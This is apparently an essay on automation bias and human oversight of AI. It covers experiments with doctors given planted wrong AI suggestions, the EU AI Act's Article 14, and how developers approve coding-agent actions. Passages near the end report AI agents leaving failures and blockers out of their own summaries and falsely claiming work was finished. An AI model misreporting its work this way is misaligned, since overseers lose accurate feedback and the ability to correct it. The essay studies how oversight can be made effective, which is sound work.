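If effort is what matters, designers might be able to encourage it without paying people. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick judgements and push people to think. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. One version made people choose before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

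Together, the three versions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People liked and trusted the most effective versions least. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they probably needed it less. Making people ask for advice is unlikely to be enough by itself, since Shaw and Nave's chatbot also answered only when people consulted it.

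### Showing people their own mistakes

Whether people follow advice also depends on how good they think they are at the task. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice. Those who overestimated their performance relied on the AI too little. Some participants took a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes.

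The tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately, but it did not reliably help them use the advice better. Overconfident people tended to rely on the AI more appropriately afterwards. People who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse, possibly because learning that they were better than they had thought made them feel superior to the AI. Judging themselves more accurately can therefore lead people to make worse decisions if they don't also judge the advisor more accurately.

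### Telling people to stay sceptical

Telling people to be careful would be much cheaper. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested such an instruction in four experiments at Paderborn University in Germany, with 131 people in total. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, first alone and then with advice from a pretend AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally 90% again.

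Before giving any advice, the experimenters told everyone that the AI was good but could make errors. They told one group to make use of its advice and the other, the sceptical group, to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They also told the sceptical group that some errors might be obvious and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. The difference in instructions had almost no effect. The sceptical group's answers matched 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group. The sceptical group also gained slightly less from right advice. Only one of the four experiments showed the expected benefit from the sceptical instruction.

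People noticed that the advice was getting worse. Their trust fell and their distrust rose, though only after accuracy had dropped below 75%, and neither had returned to its earlier level by the end. Their performance recovered once the advice improved, which suggests that they were using the advice much as before.

A single instruction at the start may be too easy to forget. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. But the instruction also had a more basic weakness. Like the general warnings to plant operators, it told people to look for errors without showing them how to recognise one. Greater suspicion does little to help people who cannot tell a real face from a generated one.

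### Matching the prompt to the user's trust

The same warning may help people who trust an AI too much but harm those who trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore varied what the AI showed according to each person's current trust. In each of 30 rounds, people answered a question, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. They received a 10-cent bonus for each correct final answer.

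In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from the language model Llama 3.1. For half of them, the AI added reasons in favour of its answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. The results below cover only questions where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| | No prompts | Prompts matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
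| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Both groups had pay and feedback throughout, yet people without prompts still accepted more than half of the wrong advice when their trust was high. The prompts seem to have made people more selective. Across the moments of low and high trust, the rate of rejecting right advice and the rate of accepting wrong advice added up to 83.5% without prompts and 68.2% with them. Somebody who accepted advice at random would score 100% however often they accepted it, so a change in overall reliance alone would not have lowered the total.

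Extra thinking time may explain part of the benefit. In earlier experiments with a simulated AI, people had to wait 15 seconds before answering whenever they saw an explanation. A 10-second pause without an explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, but it appeared before the advice, so people got no extra time to consider the advice.

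In most of these experiments, matching explanations to people's trust worked better than showing explanations every time. However, each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the method depended on them reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but none was good at identifying moments of high or low trust. The method also treats high trust as a problem even when the AI deserves it, and an assistant could use information about its users' trust to manipulate them.

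## Doctors given wrong suggestions

Many people in the puzzle experiments could not solve the puzzles themselves, so they had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Doctors spend years learning to make the judgements that medical AI now advises them on, and experiments suggest that this expertise partly protects them from wrong suggestions. However, ordinary medical work gives them few chances to find out which suggestions were wrong.

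### Planted errors in mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms for *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists placed each mammogram in a BI-RADS category, a standard scale for breast images that helps determine what happens to the patient next. They also saw a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

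| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, resisted wrong suggestions much better than the beginners did, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

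All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions. At the rates in the table, the least experienced group would have classified 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly, the middle group 64% and the most experienced group 71%. Following every suggestion would have given 70%. The less experienced readers therefore followed too much bad advice and also became less accurate by rejecting good advice.

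These figures are a poor guide to how often AI misleads radiologists at work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that the system was simulated. Its 30% error rate is much worse than a hospital would normally accept, and the ten correct suggestions at the start made it look more reliable than it was. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we can't compare readers' scores with their unaided performance to tell how much of the gap came from bad advice lowering scores and how much from good advice raising them.

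### How much experience helps

Later studies mostly agree that experience helps, but they disagree on how much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, the two least experienced followed 41.7% of the altered ones, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%.

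The overall rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. They always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, though, so practice may explain part of the improvement. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a trial of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the loss.

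Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of healthy scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found that more experienced participants were less likely to follow wrong advice, and less likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right.

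Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 laypeople, medical students and primary care physicians judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks physicians test an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence. Even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

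Expertise offers less protection when the AI fails to mark a problem, because the doctor has no claim to test. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues that used real errors made by a commercial AI. Ten readers judged 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with the AI's marks. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the median reader caught 71% alone but 39% with the AI. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared more with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

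The second result looks odd, but the suspicion scores shown with the AI's marks may explain it. On one healthy mammogram, the three marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this patient when reading alone, but only two did when reading with the AI. A low score beside a suspicious-looking patch may have reassured them.

Doctors can also use bad advice without either accepting or rejecting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and five experts had rated every option beforehand. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation made optimal decisions 56.3% of the time, whereas always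 following the recommendation would have been optimal in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians without advice made optimal decisions 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 56.3% with it.

Physicians chose the exact plan recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. However, when the advice was poor, they tended to choose a neighbouring plan, with slightly more or less of one treatment, and those plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. A simple follow rate would count these adjustments as rejections.

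### Doctors trained to question AI

Training doctors in how language models fail might add protection that medical knowledge alone does not provide. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

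Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and according to the trial's registration on MedPath, trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Three physicians then graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

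Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range from 8.3 to 19.7. That is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did harm only in those three, the loss there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The rest had no bad advice to follow, so the loss was presumably even larger among those who consulted it.

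Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to flawed advice after 20 hours of training. The trial could not show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had received it, or whether flawed advice was worse than none, because they all had access to ChatGPT.

### Rejecting good advice

Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI that is right. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals read heart traces, X-rays, knee scans and videos of the gut. They recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI that was typically about 80% accurate, then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

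In all six studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong mostly kept their answer. In five of the six, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right also kept their answer more often than they changed it, but in two of those five the difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, the AI improved accuracy by only a few percentage points. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did better by itself.

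Answering before seeing the advice probably explains some of the contrast with the mammogram experiments. Cabitza's clinicians always answered first, as Dzindolet's students had when they turned down the detector. But physicians in another study also answered first and were much more willing to change their minds, so the order can't explain all of the contrast.

In that study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians received a language model's answers with extracts from the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

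The physicians' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought that a cited source supported the model's answer:

| | Source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 34.8% | 92.0% |

It was sensible for physicians to pay attention to the sources, since the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians rating the sources thought they supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But physicians found it very hard to reject a wrong answer that came with a plausible source. The percentages in the bottom row are rough because the physician was right and the model wrong in only 48 decisions.

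Experts may under-use AI more than trainees do. In an eye disease diagnosis experiment reported in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), trainees changed their diagnosis in 75.4% of cases where the AI disagreed, and experts did so in 42.6%. Across all participants, 70.4% of changes corrected an error and 6.3% replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, so more changes might have helped. Still, experts are more often right to begin with, and some of their refusals to change will have been justified.

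### Outcomes that contradict the AI

None of these experiments tested what doctors learn from results. The closest test from 2026 is *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues. An AI classified each patient in a series, all with a fictitious disease, as having high or low sensitivity to a drug. Doctors then treated the patients and saw who recovered. The classifications were meaningless. In the second experiment the drug was also useless, because 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

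The doctors gave the drug to 78% of the patients labelled high-sensitivity and 37% of those labelled low-sensitivity. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports that the doctors did not notice that the drug had no effect, and that they did about as well as laypeople in an earlier study. Medical expertise does not seem to have helped them learn from these outcomes.

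The treatment rates explain why the outcomes were so unhelpful. Out of 100 patients labelled as having high sensitivity, a doctor treating at the average rate would give the drug to 78 and see 55 of them recover. Out of 100 labelled as having low sensitivity, the doctor would treat 37 and see 26 recover. The drug appears to succeed about twice as often in the first group only because the doctor used it about twice as often. To discover the truth, the doctor would have to compare treated and untreated patients, but following the AI leaves only 22 untreated in the first group.

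Information given before the decision has worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

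The case-by-case rating probably produced most of the benefit, because doctors cannot tell from a single benchmark figure which recommendation to doubt. The method may work less well outside the trial, since other models can catch an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one they would have made themselves. If the models share a misconception, the light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong. Because the trial tested a warning, it does not show whether doctors would do better after learning about their own past mistakes about when to rely on recommendations.

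### One mammogram from reading to result

In the experiments, researchers knew the right answer to every case, but a radiologist at work usually does not. In a hypothetical case, a 55-year-old woman has a routine mammogram that shows a small cancer, and the AI fails to mark it. The radiologist notices a faint shadow, sees no mark beside it and records a normal result. The woman gets a letter saying all is well, and nobody orders a biopsy that could reveal the mistake.

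Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and her doctor refers her to a clinic in another city. A biopsy there shows cancer, and the pathologist tells the surgeon, who has little reason to contact the radiologist. The result becomes feedback about the AI only if somebody finds the old mammogram, judges whether the cancer was already visible, and recovers what the AI displayed that day. Some screening programmes review earlier images, but by then the radiologist will have forgotten the case and the hospital may have updated the software. If the next routine screening finds the cancer instead, doctors may even mistake it for a new tumour caught early.

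The radiologist's decision determines whether a prompt answer exists at all:

| | Radiologist recalls the patient | Radiologist records a normal result |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks the spot | Tests show within weeks whether the mark was right | No test, so a cancer that the radiologist wrongly dismissed stays hidden |
| AI leaves it unmarked | Tests can reveal that the AI missed a cancer | No test, so a cancer that both missed may never come to light |

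Even researchers have to wait to learn the true outcome. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* counted a case as cancer based on a biopsy, but as healthy only after a later examination found nothing. In Chen's study, the healthy mammogram with three marks had three years of follow-up.

Radiologists therefore learn much more from ordinary work about an AI's false alarms than about its misses. Chen's readers dismissed more of the false marks and overlooked more of the unmarked cancers, as one would expect if they had learned this way, although the study cannot show that this was the reason. The problem can also be self-reinforcing, because a radiologist who comes to trust the absence of a mark will call back fewer unmarked patients for tests that could reveal a miss.

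Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* called a way to flag the AI's mistakes a "must-have". *ECR* (Carey, 2026), a report from a radiology congress, describes a pilot project to let radiologists reject AI findings inside their image system. Sergey Morozov, one of the session's leaders, insisted that "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected". A rejection records only the radiologist's opinion, which may be wrong, and if the radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, there is no rejection to check. To find these missed cancers, a hospital would have to trace later diagnoses back to mammograms that nobody had questioned.

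## Human oversight: a European rule and the approval of coding agents

A hospital can choose whether to trace missed cancers back to the AI that failed to mark them. The European Union is going further with a law that requires someone to be in a position to notice the errors of certain AI systems. Many software developers are already in that position because they are asked to approve actions by the AI agents that write their code. Both arrangements depend on the person actually noticing the errors.

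### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sift job applications. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

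The current text of *Article 14*, which the European Commission has put online, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias, but the article doesn't require anyone to show that they rely on it less.

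The article requires a specific check only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses of such systems.

None of this is binding yet. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Article 14 will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. It will apply to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies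 had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies could follow to comply.

The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas critics of human oversight think it offers too little protection.

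### Whether awareness helps

Ben Green made the general case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect and, worse, that the promise of a human check can make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

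Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act places the duty mainly on providers, although automation bias also depends on the work setting. For example, competing tasks make people complacent, and a provider has little control over how many tasks an overseer has. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk itself.

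The experiments support these doubts about awareness. Peters and Scharlau found that telling people to stay sceptical made almost no difference to which advice they followed. The plant operators who received only a warning still overlooked failures.

Awareness is only one item on Article 14's list, which also includes the ability to interpret, override and stop a system. Defenders of the article can argue that these abilities give an overseer real power, but the power to override helps only once somebody has noticed a problem. The second officer of the Royal Majesty could have switched to manual steering at any time that evening, but did so only when the ship swerved, minutes before it ran aground.

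The duty to help overseers understand a system's limits is more promising, because it could make them more selective about when to rely on the system, as Ben became when he learned about the blurred photographs. Its effect will depend largely on how specific providers have to be. A list of the conditions under which the system tends to fail would give overseers something to check, but a statement that accuracy may vary would do little more than a general warning.

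Green proposes stricter requirements than those in Article 14. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review that evidence.

### More freedom and more interruptions

A coding agent writes software and takes actions such as running commands and changing files. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action unless they had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

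Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving each step beforehand to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, however, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

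The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better monitoring. Users who switch approvals off can no longer object by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt instead. Interruptions could therefore increase even if people objected no more often overall. Many interruptions are also not corrections. Claude, which classified the reasons, attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. If those shares are the same for everyone, new users interrupted 1.6% of turns to correct the agent or add context, and experienced users interrupted 2.9%.

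The experienced users may also be unusual. Anthropic's figures for automatic approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a user who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February would have averaged about five a day. People who used it that heavily may have been comfortable with automation from the start.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know whether people interrupt when the agent is going wrong. The interruption rate has the same weakness as Ann's and Ben's follow rates, because a user who interrupted 9% of turns at random would have the same rate as one who interrupted 9% of turns but only when the agent was going wrong.

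### What developers say they check

Independent surveys suggest that developers watch for some problems much more than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. The most common reason for intervening, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

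Interrupting works well when an agent has misunderstood a task, because the mistake usually continues for a while. A user who checks after ten minutes loses only ten minutes' work. But a command that deletes a database may finish before anybody can react. Approving fewer actions and interrupting more often is therefore a sensible way to supervise reversible work, but a poor way to prevent irreversible damage.

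Wu and colleagues looked for signs that experienced users add other safeguards to compensate for the freedom they give their agents, and found none. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey.

Developers who reviewed code closely were only slightly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%) than those who did not (43%). Adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents hardly changed the gap. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot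 show that awareness makes anyone careless, but the finding raises doubts about a law that depends on awareness.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found further signs of selective attention. About 77% said they check more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 34% had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32% watched the agent less after it had performed reliably. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar, "so after that, I stopped caring".

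Reading a request more carefully does not help when it doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents and file systems, examined 290 reports of file mishaps and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without being asked, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

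### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone does not show over-trust, because at least 97% of the actions may well have been safe. To test whether people were paying attention, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

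The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a natural explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. None of them was working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

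An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so a person reviewing the commands it passed would have added very little protection. However, the catch rate means little without the number of safe commands blocked by mistake, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure does not separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

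Anthropic was testing its own product, and in August 2026 it made auto mode the default on most of its plans. It also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted test because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

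Letting people write their own rules beforehand may not solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of every action and with a model that decided some cases and referred the rest. Participants supervised the same simulated day, in which seven actions went beyond the agent's task. Salerno and colleagues report that the users' rules blocked fewer of these actions than either alternative. In most cases, a person had explicitly approved the overreaching action.

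### Why reliable systems teach overseers little

To learn when a system fails, an overseer has to see it fail. If a system is right with probability *r* and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* checked cases is *rⁿ*. The figures in the table hold only if the overseer recognises every error in the cases they check.

| System's accuracy | Chance of no error in 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Cases needed if the overseer checks one in ten |
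|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 59 | 590 |
| 99% | 61% | 299 | 2,990 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 29,950 |

An overseer who checks one case in ten needs 500 cases to complete the 50 checks in the second column. Those checks provide some information about overall reliability. A clean record is about eight times as likely from the 99% system as from the 95% one, so an overseer who was unsure which they had would be right to think it more likely to be the 99% system. But a clean record doesn't show which cases the system gets wrong. An overseer of the 99% system would need to check about 1,000 cases to see ten errors and perhaps notice what they have in common.

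Careless checking makes this worse. If overseers catch only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did with the planted command, they have a 71% chance of finding no errors in 50 checks of the 95% system. Overseers who catch every error have a 61% chance of finding none in 50 checks of the 99% system. An inattentive overseer can therefore rate a worse system more highly, which gives them even less reason to pay attention.

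Developers get much more feedback on an agent's code than on its actions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final saved versions. Faulty code often fails as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a command that exposes a password may have no visible effect. This difference could help explain why Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its permission requests. Another reason is probably that plans are more a matter of taste.

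### When the agent reports on itself

Many people learn how an agent's work went by reading the agent's own summary. If the summary leaves out failures, they receive false feedback. If an agent is right 95% of the time but leaves out four out of five of its failures, it will appear to be right 99% of the time to anyone who reads only its reports.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which the accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers under the heading "Blocker Deception". An overseer would find it hard to tell such an omission from an honest mistake, as the people advised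 by always-wrong chatbots did.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Feedback should therefore come from something the agent does not write, such as an automatic log of its commands or a test it cannot alter. Only 20% of those developers logged or audited their agents' actions, although 58% of practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted persistent records or audit logs.

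### Planted errors

If real errors are too rare to learn from, an organisation can add harmless ones. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. This gives screeners regular practice and prompt, accurate feedback, which ordinary bags don't provide.

Laboratory research suggests that such practice makes people more willing to report a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one, but no worse at distinguishing images with a target from those without. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback made people more willing to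 report targets, and the effect lasted through later periods with rare targets and no feedback.

Practice with planted errors may therefore be less useful to overseers who cannot work out what a command does than to those who would recognise a dangerous one if they stopped to read it. An organisation should also count how many safe actions overseers refuse after this practice, because overseers who merely became more suspicious would catch more planted errors too.

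The planted errors need to resemble the real ones, because plant operators who had practised with missed alarms were no better at catching wrong diagnoses. Similarly, an overseer trained on crude deletion commands might still approve a subtle leak of data. If one prompt in 50 is a test and one in 1,000 is a real danger, about 95% of the dangerous prompts an overseer sees will be tests, and some overseers might start approving them because they expect nothing to happen. Overseers should therefore learn immediately when they have approved a test and what it would have done.

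The experiment with 1,053 testers shows that planting errors is feasible for coding agents, but it measured the testers' attention at a single prompt. It did not test whether people told about their mistakes would catch the next dangerous command.

### Audited samples

An audit thoroughly checks a random sample of real cases, including those the overseer accepted without question. It can uncover errors that both the machine and the overseer missed, like the cancers on mammograms that no one had queried. The auditors should form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer, because even physicians defer more to the machine when they see its answer first.

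Audits need large samples when errors are rare. A sample of 300 cases from a system that is right 99% of the time will contain about three errors, too few to reveal much of a pattern. If auditors find no errors in 300 cases, they can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error. Auditors can find more errors by sampling more heavily from risky actions, such as deletions or access to passwords, but they then need to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate.

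Planted errors show what share of errors the overseer catches, while audits show how many the system makes. Suppose an audit shows that 1% of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and planted errors show that its overseer catches 13.6% of harmful actions. About 86 of the 100 harmful actions will get through. A company could not work this out if it knew only the agent's accuracy, or only that a person approved every action.

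Article 14 does not explicitly require either method, but it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the technical standards could specify how to test this. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards draw on research into automation bias. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, so they still had time to ask for evidence of how many errors overseers catch.
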